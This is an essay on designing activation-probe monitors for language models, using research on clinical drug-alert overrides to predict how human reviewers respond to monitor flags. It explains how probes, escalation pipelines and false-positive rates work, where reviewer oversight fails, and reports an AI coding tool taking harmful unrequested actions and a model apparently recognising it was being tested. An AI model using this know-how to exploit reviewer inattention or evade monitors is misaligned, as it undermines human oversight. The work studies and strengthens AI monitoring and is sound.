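# Designing activation monitors that human reviewers will heed: what research on clinical alerts predicts

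## Activation monitors, clinical alerts and how both are scored

An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text, and flags cases where they resemble those that accompany harmful content or conduct. Developers use these monitors to guard against misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google now runs on the public versions of its Gemini model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists activation classifiers among the safeguards the company added for GPT-5.6.

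Other software handles most of what a probe flags, but some cases go to a human reviewer, a step known as escalation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such arrangement for the company's own training runs. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces and pass suspect activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its available written reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

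How well an arrangement like this works depends on what the person does with the alert. Monitors of language models are too new to have produced much evidence about this. Hospitals have a great deal of it, since their software has warned doctors about prescriptions for more than two decades.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A person can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, but a classifier can learn which patterns in them go with, say, a request for malicious code.

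Training starts from labelled examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They had another language model, GPT-4o, write the examples. A furious complaint about negligence on a building site counted as high-stakes, and an argument about where to have dinner counted as low-stakes. They also discarded examples that relied too heavily on give-away words such as "minor" or "trivial", since a probe trained on those might learn to detect the words instead of the stakes.

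The developer then runs every example through the model and saves the activations from one layer, usually somewhere in the middle. McKenzie and colleagues settled on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, after testing the alternatives. What remains is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, treat as the baseline for the whole field. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put it in one line. Average the activations over all the tokens of a text, which leaves a single list of D numbers, z₁ to z_D, and compute

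score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

Each weight w sets how much one of the numbers raises or lowers the score, and b shifts the total. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The probe is "linear" because the score is a weighted sum of the numbers; more elaborate probes pass the numbers through a small neural network first.

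In use, the probe computes this probability for each new conversation and flags it if the probability exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more of the true cases but also flags more of the harmless ones.

Averaging over all the tokens gives one score per conversation. A developer who wants to cut off an answer partway through needs a score at each token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a probe that does this at Anthropic. Their labels applied to whole exchanges, but the probe had to score each token, and a single token with an unusual activation could get a harmless exchange flagged. They therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens, so that only a consistent run of high scores counts. In long documents, averaging hides a few harmful lines among thousands of harmless tokens.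 For that reason, one design that Kramár and colleagues tested uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the mean.

All of this takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer. The main alternative is a text monitor, a language model or classifier that reads the monitored model's inputs, outputs or written reasoning. Kramár and colleagues note that processing the conversation a second time can double the computing bill if the second model is about as capable as the first. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe used around a millionth of the computation of text monitors with comparable performance. Tillman and Mossing point out that a probe may need a substantial number of labelled examples for training, whereas one can ask a language model whether a passage contains harassment without any training data. Once the probe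 is trained, though, a developer can run it on every conversation, which is when the arithmetic further down begins to matter.

Probes may also pick up things that the text does not show. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, presents software for running probes during live generation and observes that the relevant signals are present while the model is still processing its input. A probe can therefore raise a flag before the model writes anything objectionable, which no classifier of output text can do. A more ambitious hope is that probes can detect deception. Anthropic trained simple linear probes for this purpose, reasoning that a model may be unable to deceive without some internal trace of the deception, however innocent its output looks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, offer some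 support with a different method, which translates activations into readable descriptions. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although it had written nothing to suggest this.

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, for a given model, the activations are a fixed function of the input text. Anyone who has all of that text therefore has, in principle, all the information the activations could reveal about the case. A probe that outperforms a text monitor has found this information in a form that is easier to use, so its success does not prove that the model has a hidden intention.

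### From an order to an override

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice, often while they order drugs or laboratory tests electronically. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of primary care, describes typical uses, such as prompting a clinician to adjust a dose for the patient's kidney function or warning that two drugs interact dangerously.

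Allergy alerts are among the simplest clinical alerts. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) reviewed 69 articles about them in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. Suppose a patient's allergy list has included penicillin for years, and a doctor orders amoxicillin, a drug of the same family. The software compares the order with the list. Because its rules cover related drugs as well as exact matches, it shows a warning before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order and choose another drug, or continue and record a reason. Légat and colleagues found the same reasons recurring across studies: the patient had tolerated the drug before, the benefit outweighed the risk, the allergy needed only monitoring, or the alert was clinically unimportant. An override means continuing despite an alert, or dismissing it without taking the recommended action.

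The doctor in this example may well be right. One study in the review looked at patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance despite a negative skin test. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their record without proper grounds. Any later order for a related drug could then set off the alert again.

Some alerts don't interrupt the doctor. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) describes a system that shows its message under the prescription line while the doctor is still typing, in red, orange or blue depending on how serious it is. The message disappears if the doctor revises the order as advised, and it never blocks the work.

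Electronic ordering systems record which alert appeared, what the prescriber did next and, often, why. Hospitals have therefore accumulated a long history of responses to alerts in ordinary work, without having to set up experiments. The counts that Légat and colleagues collected go back to 2001, when prescribers in one study overrode 72 of 105 allergy alerts, or 69%. By 2006 the rate in that study was 81%. At two large academic medical centres, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83% in 2004 to 88% in 2013. Override rates are also high for alerts about interacting drugs. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 of these alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, during 2020 and found that physicians overrode 92%.

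In a third of the overrides, the physicians in Medina said they would monitor the patient as recommended, which was the most common reason given. In another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. So in most cases, physicians who overrode the alert said they intended to follow its advice. An override rate measures how often people override alerts, but not whether they were right to do so. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on whether overrides were appropriate, meaning that expert review judged them correct for the case at hand.

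### How many of the alerts are true

Override rates describe the people. To describe the alerts, whether they come from a drug database or from a probe, one needs a few standard quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly of the kind sought. Sensitivity is the share of those true cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. None of these tells a reviewer how far to trust the alert on the screen. For that the reviewer needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true:

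PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged, so it covers every alert.

Suppose a service has one million sessions a day, of which 10 are bad, and its monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

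| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The monitor catches nine bad sessions and misses one. It also produces about 1,000 false alerts (0.1% of a million sessions), so its PPV is 9 in roughly 1,009, or about 0.9%. A reviewer who checks 50 alerts a day would find a true one about every two days.

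A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, since catching all 10 bad sessions would raise the PPV only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 8%. The base rate matters just as much. With 1,000 bad sessions in the million and the original monitor, nearly half of all alerts would be true. A probe that is a nuisance in one setting can therefore be useful in another where bad sessions are more common.

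The effect also appears at much higher base rates. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text monitor on deliberately difficult material, and the monitor flagged only 1.3% of the harmless English texts. Suppose that one text in a hundred were harmful. Only 18 to 36% of the monitor's flags would then be correct in the three categories where it flagged any harmless texts, which include bullying and social engineering. It flagged no harmless texts in the other three categories, but each of those tests contained fewer than 120 harmless texts, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct.

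Very low false positive rates are hard to establish. Gao gives a formula for the minimum number of independent harmless cases a developer needs to certify a threshold. Certifying a false positive rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 cases. For the 0.1% rate in the example above, the formula gives almost 3,000, and those cases would have to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on.

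The effect of a false positive rate also depends on whether it applies to each session or each check. The 0.1% in the example applies to whole sessions, but a probe that scores every token, or every step of a long task, has many chances to raise a false alarm within one session. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks, and 64% over twenty. If the monitor in the example had a rate of 0.1% per check and made ten independent checks in each session, false alerts would rise from about 1,000 a day to nearly 10,000. Real checks within a session are seldom independent, because neighbouring passages tend to resemble one another, so the true figure would probably fall between those two.

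### What the hospital record might predict

A human reviewer has to deal with the nine true alerts and the thousand false ones, and prescribers in a comparable position override most of the alerts they see. The question is what we can predict from their record about human reviewers of activation monitors, and how to design alerts that those reviewers will heed. The clinical research is about prescribing, so any application of its findings to AI is an inference, and the same findings can support different inferences.

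One view is that people stop paying attention when they get many alerts, so reviewers who dismiss false alerts all day will eventually dismiss a true one. The clinical literature calls this decline in response alert fatigue, though researchers dispute its definition. A second view is that most overrides are correct responses to bad alerts. If so, a high override rate is a reason to fix the alerts and only weak evidence that the reviewers are at fault. A third view is that machines should filter alerts before anyone sees them. In this design, called a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens every case and passes selected ones to a monitor that uses more, so reviewers see only the few cases that remain.

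## The view that people stop attending when alerts are many

According to the fatigue view, every alert, true or false, uses up some of a person's attention, and after many false alerts people come to expect the next one to be false too. For activation monitors, the view predicts that a reviewer becomes less likely to catch a harmful case as the number of harmless cases flagged alongside it grows. If so, a developer can't make up for a noisy monitor by hiring careful reviewers, because the false alerts will make them less careful.

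### How often prescribers override alerts

In the 2025 preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates vary even more for other kinds of alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, rates for alerts about prescribing to elderly patients ranged from 2.1% to 87.1%.

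Override rates for allergy alerts are near the top of the range. At a teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices, prescribers overrode 81.1% of some 158,000 allergy alerts over three years, according to Légat and colleagues. The highest recent figure is 98.9%, from a large academic hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts there in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any.

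Prescribers in Birmingham overrode 98.5% of alerts about recorded reactions that were potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% of alerts about other recorded reactions. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would point to fatigue, because people who have stopped reading alerts will treat all types alike. Physicians at the hospital also told Masud and colleagues informally that they often know when a false alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it.

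There are two reasons for caution about the Birmingham figures. The hospital's override rate for all interruptive alerts was 81.3%, so its doctors did treat allergy alerts differently from other kinds. In 70% of the allergy alerts, the patient had already received the drug, so many of the overrides may have been correct.

The override rate has also risen in some hospitals. Légat and colleagues describe an increase between 2004 and 2013 across all drug allergies. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, looked only at opioids, which set off more drug-allergy alerts than any other drugs. They analysed 342,338 alerts from two Boston hospitals over the same decade and found that the override rate rose, reaching 89.7% in 2013.

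A hospital's override rate can rise for reasons other than doctors growing tired of alerts. Over ten years, staff change, allergy lists get longer and hospitals revise their alert rules, so the alerts of 2013 may have been less relevant than those of 2004. To show fatigue, researchers have to follow the same people or the same alert and rule out such changes.

Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working measure of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes the link between alert volume and fatigue that needs testing. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. By that standard, a doctor who dismisses 95% of alerts in the first month and 95% in the twelfth shows no fatigue over the year. The doctor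 may still be missing important warnings, but the cause would have to be something other than fatigue, or fatigue that set in before the year began.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two mechanisms that are both called alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort through, and uninformative alerts make the sorting harder. The second is desensitisation, in which an alert works best when it is new and loses its effect as the same person keeps seeing it. The two can operate together, but they call for different remedies. A hospital would remove useless alerts to reduce overload, and would retire old alerts or change their appearance so that they seem new to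 counter desensitisation.

Ancker and colleagues tested the two explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The records held almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them.

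If overload were responsible, clinicians should accept fewer reminders when they have more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. The amount of work made no difference, whether measured in patients or visits, but the acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms with each additional reminder per visit. For example, if clinicians who received three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, one would expect those who received four to accept about 14%.

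Repetition was also linked to lower acceptance. About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in this share. Nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats, and clinicians who had overridden such an alert once overrode it again 99.9% of the time.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted six reminders introduced during the study. They expected monthly acceptance to peak early and then decline, but only one reminder followed that pattern. It concerned flu vaccination for patients over 65, and the researchers thought the decline probably reflected the season, since patients who come in late in the winter have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then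 slowly fell, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

These results support overload more firmly than they rule out desensitisation. The six new reminders were few, and they went to clinicians who were already receiving thousands a year and may have already stopped paying attention to reminders in general. The drug alerts could not show whether desensitisation occurred, because the typical clinician accepted almost none of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further.

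The evidence for overload also has gaps. It comes from comparing clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders per visit may differ in other ways. Clinicians may also respond poorly to repeated reminders because the repeats contain nothing new, rather than because of fatigue. Contrary to what overload would predict, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspected that some unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, explained this result.

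If reviewers of AI monitors behave like these clinicians, reducing repeated alerts is an obvious first step. When a probe flags one session many times, a developer could group those flags into a single case, so that the reviewer decides about the session once instead of dismissing the same concern repeatedly.

General practitioners also seem to describe overload more than boredom with any one message. Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care*, brought together nine studies, five of them British, that had asked doctors about alerts and reminders. In four of the studies, doctors said there were too many to process. One doctor described a screen so busy that "you don't see everything". Another would work through three or four of six or seven reminders, then leave the next because it would add five or ten minutes to the consultation. A third compared a pop-up to someone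 bursting into the room while a patient was there.

Many of the same doctors valued the alerts. In five of the nine studies, doctors said that reminders could make care safer by prompting them to reconsider a decision, and one thought that even an alert dismissed at once had given them a "millisecond" of thought. The interviews suggest that doctors object to the number of alerts and the time they take, and that many would welcome fewer, more relevant ones, but interviews can't establish how often doctors miss something important.

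### Following the same people over time

Some longer studies do find a decline. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* covers 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul over 18 months from July 2016, starting in the year the hospital introduced its new record system. They overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, a fairly low rate, perhaps because the messages didn't interrupt their work. But override rates began to climb after about a year, and were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. The number of alerts also rose after the first year, so overload could explain the change as easily as desensitisation. The researchers did not assess whether the additional overrides were mistakes.

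An earlier study by Embi and Leonard followed alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. Ancker and colleagues cite it as evidence for desensitisation. Over 36 weeks, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%. The referral rate fell further, from about 33% to 9%, according to a trade-press report, Health Data Management's *Study*. Fatigue could explain these declines, or the doctors may have already considered most of their suitable patients by the later weeks.

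*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) followed a single alert from its first day at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert reminded physicians to check whether patients still needed their urinary catheters, which can cause infections. Between March 2017 and December 2018, 1,152 physicians saw it 66,049 times and dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed more than half of the alerts within two seconds. On average, physicians took 5.9 seconds to deal with the alert the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth time.

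Wang and colleagues proposed that dismissal becomes a habit, and used a simple learning rule to measure the habit's strength, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 if the physician acted on it, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. H starts at 0 for every physician because none had seen this reminder before. With α at 0.05, one of the values the researchers tried, ten dismissals in a row bring H to 0.40 and sixty bring it to 0.95. Acting on the alert once at that point lowers H only to about 0.91, so in this model an easily formed habit of dismissal is slow to fade.

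Physicians with higher values of H were more likely to dismiss the next alert, and to do so within a second or two. This held at every level of seniority from intern to specialist. But H is in effect a running average of a physician's past choices, with recent ones counting for more, so it would also predict dismissals if the physician kept having the same good reason to dismiss. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe an association and do not say that habit caused the dismissals.

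The shorter handling times are also ambiguous, since anyone who has read the same message 59 times can recognise it without rereading it. The alert's design encouraged quick dismissal too, because the reminder came back every time a physician opened the patient's record until that physician ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. It appeared more than 30 times for the average patient.

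Doctors describe something like the habit that Wang and colleagues had in mind. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Some had broken the pattern after changing roles or making a mistake, but one explained that when nothing goes wrong for a long time, "you desensitize yourself again". If AI reviewers are similar, a missed case might sharpen their attention only for a while. Yet many of the doctors did not feel fatigued by alerts they could recognise and dismiss quickly, and some still found such alerts useful, so speed alone is a poor sign that someone has stopped thinking.

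Some alerts also keep their effect over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 34% to 40% of the warnings each year, with no significant trend. The alert was rare, at no more than about 600 a year, which would fit the fatigue view. But clinicians may also have kept responding because the warning gave them new information.

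### A dangerous command among routine prompts

All of these studies count dismissals, but a dismissal may be the right decision. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, the right decision was known in advance. The experiment concerned Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's AI model write software and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the tool shows the user a permission prompt to approve or refuse before it runs a command or changes a file.

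Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval caused no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

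The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic classifier, a text monitor that can approve or block commands in the user's place, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases in which the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
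| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), so human review in this form would have added very little to the classifier.

Testers also performed worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout. The fatigue view predicts the testers' decline, and because these commands were dangerous, blocking fewer of them meant making fewer correct decisions.

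Even so, the decline explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept blocking commands at their early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179, only 36 more than they did, and still approved about 874. They were already approving most commands before a long session could have tired them. They may already have been fatigued by years of clicking through similar prompts, but they may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger, or have trusted the software. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

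The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized that command's position. If it didn't, testers who click quickly and read little may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would explain some of the apparent decline.

The setting also limits what one can infer. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and people may take more care when a mistake could destroy their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

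Unlike a permission prompt, which the tool shows for ordinary commands too, a flag from an activation probe is at least some evidence of harm. A reviewer who knows this may look more closely, though how closely probably depends on how often the flags turn out to be true.

Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Neither figure shows how many approvals were mistakes, and since most commands are probably safe, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Nor does the rise from 93% to 97% show that attention declined, because the two posts may cover different users and versions of the tool.

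The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work, so they have not stopped reviewing what the tool shows them. A plan arrives less often than a permission prompt and sets the direction of the whole task, so reading it is more likely to be useful. Users can also reject a harmless plan because they would prefer a different approach. The difference between their responses to plans and to permission prompts therefore fits the fatigue view, but it fits equally well with people focusing their attention where they expect it to matter.

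Some evidence suggests that inattentive approval does harm in practice. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, users could choose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

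Many users stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely. A reviewer employed to check a monitor's alerts normally could not turn them off, and the closest alternative would be to dismiss each one without reading it.

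## The view that most overrides are correct answers to bad alerts

On this view, a high override rate is mostly evidence about the quality of the alerts, not the people overriding them. If 95 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant, a careful prescriber will override about 95, and one who overrode only 60 would be doing worse. The Claude Code users who approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of plans may likewise be putting their attention where it is useful. To test this view, researchers have to check patients' records to see how many overrides were right.

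### How researchers judge an override

Researchers first write criteria for each type of alert, using published guidelines and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Then they check the patient's chart against the criteria. For example, an override of an allergy alert might count as appropriate if the chart shows the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction.

People who review the same charts mostly reach the same verdict. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that reviewers apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong, and a chart may leave out something the doctor knew.

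An override can be appropriate even when the alert is correct. For example, a doctor who is correctly warned that two drugs interact may reasonably order both and add a blood test to watch for harm. For this reason, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, assessed the alert and the doctor's response separately. Most studies assess only the override, so their figures probably overstate how many alerts were false.

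Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, and the share depended heavily on the type of alert. Two of those studies are by Nanji and colleagues, one of outpatients and one of inpatients. The inpatient study was larger, with nearly 340,000 overrides at a single hospital, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a US government summary.

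| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, range across studies | Nanji and colleagues, outpatients | Nanji and colleagues, hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 83–100% | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% | 82% | 98% |
| Dose | 44–89% | – | – |
| Interacting drugs | 0–84% | 12% | 62% |
| Patient's age | 14–57% | 39% | – |
| Kidney function | 12–88% | 12% | – |

These ranges come from the individual results that Poly and colleagues tabulate; their abstract gives somewhat different ones for allergy, interaction and kidney alerts.

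The view mostly holds for allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, but not for kidney alerts, which warn that a patient's kidneys may not clear a drug safely. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, judged only 29.4% of 289 kidney-alert overrides appropriate. There are exceptions for allergy alerts too. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, found that allergy alerts were the ones prescribers at two Saudi hospitals most often overrode wrongly.

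Estimates of the share of drug-interaction overrides that were appropriate vary so much that differences in method must explain part of the gap. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* put the share at 68.2%, against 12% in Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, although both covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011 and had several authors in common. For the 68.2% figure, the researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Since about two-thirds of these overrides were appropriate, heavy overriding doesn't seem to be mostly carelessness. The researchers didn't examine prescribers who override less, so we don't know whether a larger share of their overrides would have been appropriate.

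### Overrides of "very severe" alerts in Leuven

At the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, a working group of doctors and pharmacists reviewed the more serious drug interactions in a commercial database and classed the worst as "very severe". To continue past one of these alerts, a prescriber has to type a reason and confirm it with a password. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts between January 2019 and January 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, even though their own colleagues had picked out these interactions as important.

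The hospital's pharmacists also review overrides every day except Sunday. They read the reasons that prescribers typed and write to the treating doctor if they think the drug combination is a problem. They reviewed 14,320 overrides in this period and made a recommendation in 453 cases, or 3.2%. In the rest, they thought the interaction was irrelevant or the override was justified.

Most of the false alerts had one of two causes. One was that the software looked for interacting drugs prescribed up to seven days before or after the new order. If a patient stops taking one anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and starts another two days later, as often happens around an operation, both orders fall inside that window. The software then warns of dangerous bleeding, even though the patient never takes both drugs at once. Combinations of anticoagulants produced half of all the very severe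 alerts. Prescribers overrode 92.2% of these, usually giving the reason "no concurrent therapy".

The other cause was missing information about the patient. Nearly a third of the alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can both lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A long QT interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The software didn't use ECG results, so it gave the same warning even when a patient's recent ECG was normal.

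The 3.2% is not the share of alerts that were true, because pharmacists reviewed only overrides, and fewer than half of those. Van De Sijpe and colleagues also point out that a doctor may have overridden an alert and then stopped one of the drugs or ordered an ECG before the pharmacist looked. In that case the alert worked, although the log shows an override. Nearly half of the 173 doctors who answered the hospital's survey said an interaction alert had led them to change a prescription in the previous three months, though only about one in ten of those invited replied.

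Some alerts were also better than the average. Pharmacists made a recommendation in 12.6% of the overrides they reviewed for combinations of certain statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) with certain antibiotics, compared with 1.1% for the most common combination of anticoagulants.

An alert can also be medically sound but reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted clinicians to check a patient's home medications when the patient was admitted to hospital. It also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record, and that clinician could do little except dismiss it.

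### Removing false alerts with data the hospital already holds

If bad alerts are the problem, hospitals can often fix them with information already in their records. At the Birmingham hospital, only 9.7% of allergy alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. Masud and colleagues compared the alerts with the hospital's records of drugs given, and estimated that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts because the patient had apparently tolerated the drug.

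The higher figure includes every alert for a drug the patient had received before, while the lower one includes only those where the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because a dose given before that date may be the one that caused the reaction. Masud and colleagues also assumed, without checking for reactions, that patients had tolerated the drugs they had received, and they did not switch off any alerts.

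A large academic hospital in Rochester, New York, suppressed alerts that appeared when a patient allergic to one beta-lactam, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin, was due to receive another. Cross-reactions within the family are uncommon, and clinicians had been overriding 57.5% of these alerts. *Clinician Alert Interactions and Antibiotic Exposure in Beta-Lactam Allergic Patients* (Foster, Quartuccio and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among allergic patients for whom a clinician ordered a beta-lactam, the share who received an antibiotic within 24 hours rose from 57% to 75% after the change, and the antibiotic was more often a beta-lactam.

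The researchers found no difference in the use of injected epinephrine, the emergency treatment for a severe allergic reaction. Severe reactions are rare, so the study could have missed a small increase, and epinephrine use would not reveal milder reactions. The hospital had also trained its clinicians and updated its guidelines, which may explain some of the change in prescribing. Still, the result suggests that obeying false alerts can do harm by keeping patients from getting a suitable drug.

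Correcting the allergy list would be a more lasting remedy. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* discusses software that could suggest downgrading a recorded penicillin allergy once a patient has taken amoxicillin without trouble. Hospitals would have to decide whether to let software change that part of the record.

Better alerts get higher acceptance rates. Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite a study by Muylle and colleagues in which acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 6.3% to 25.5% after the software began using a suitable time window for each interaction and more information about the patient. But acceptance can rise even if nobody behaves differently. If prescribers accept 63 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removes 753 that they would have overridden anyway, they still accept 63, but now out of 247, which is 25.5%. To show that people respond better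 to the remaining alerts, researchers would have to find that prescribers catch more of the real dangers.

### When the override is wrong

Wrong overrides do harm some patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at adverse drug events (injuries from a drug), and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. One study of intensive care found 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was widest for kidney alerts, with 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones.

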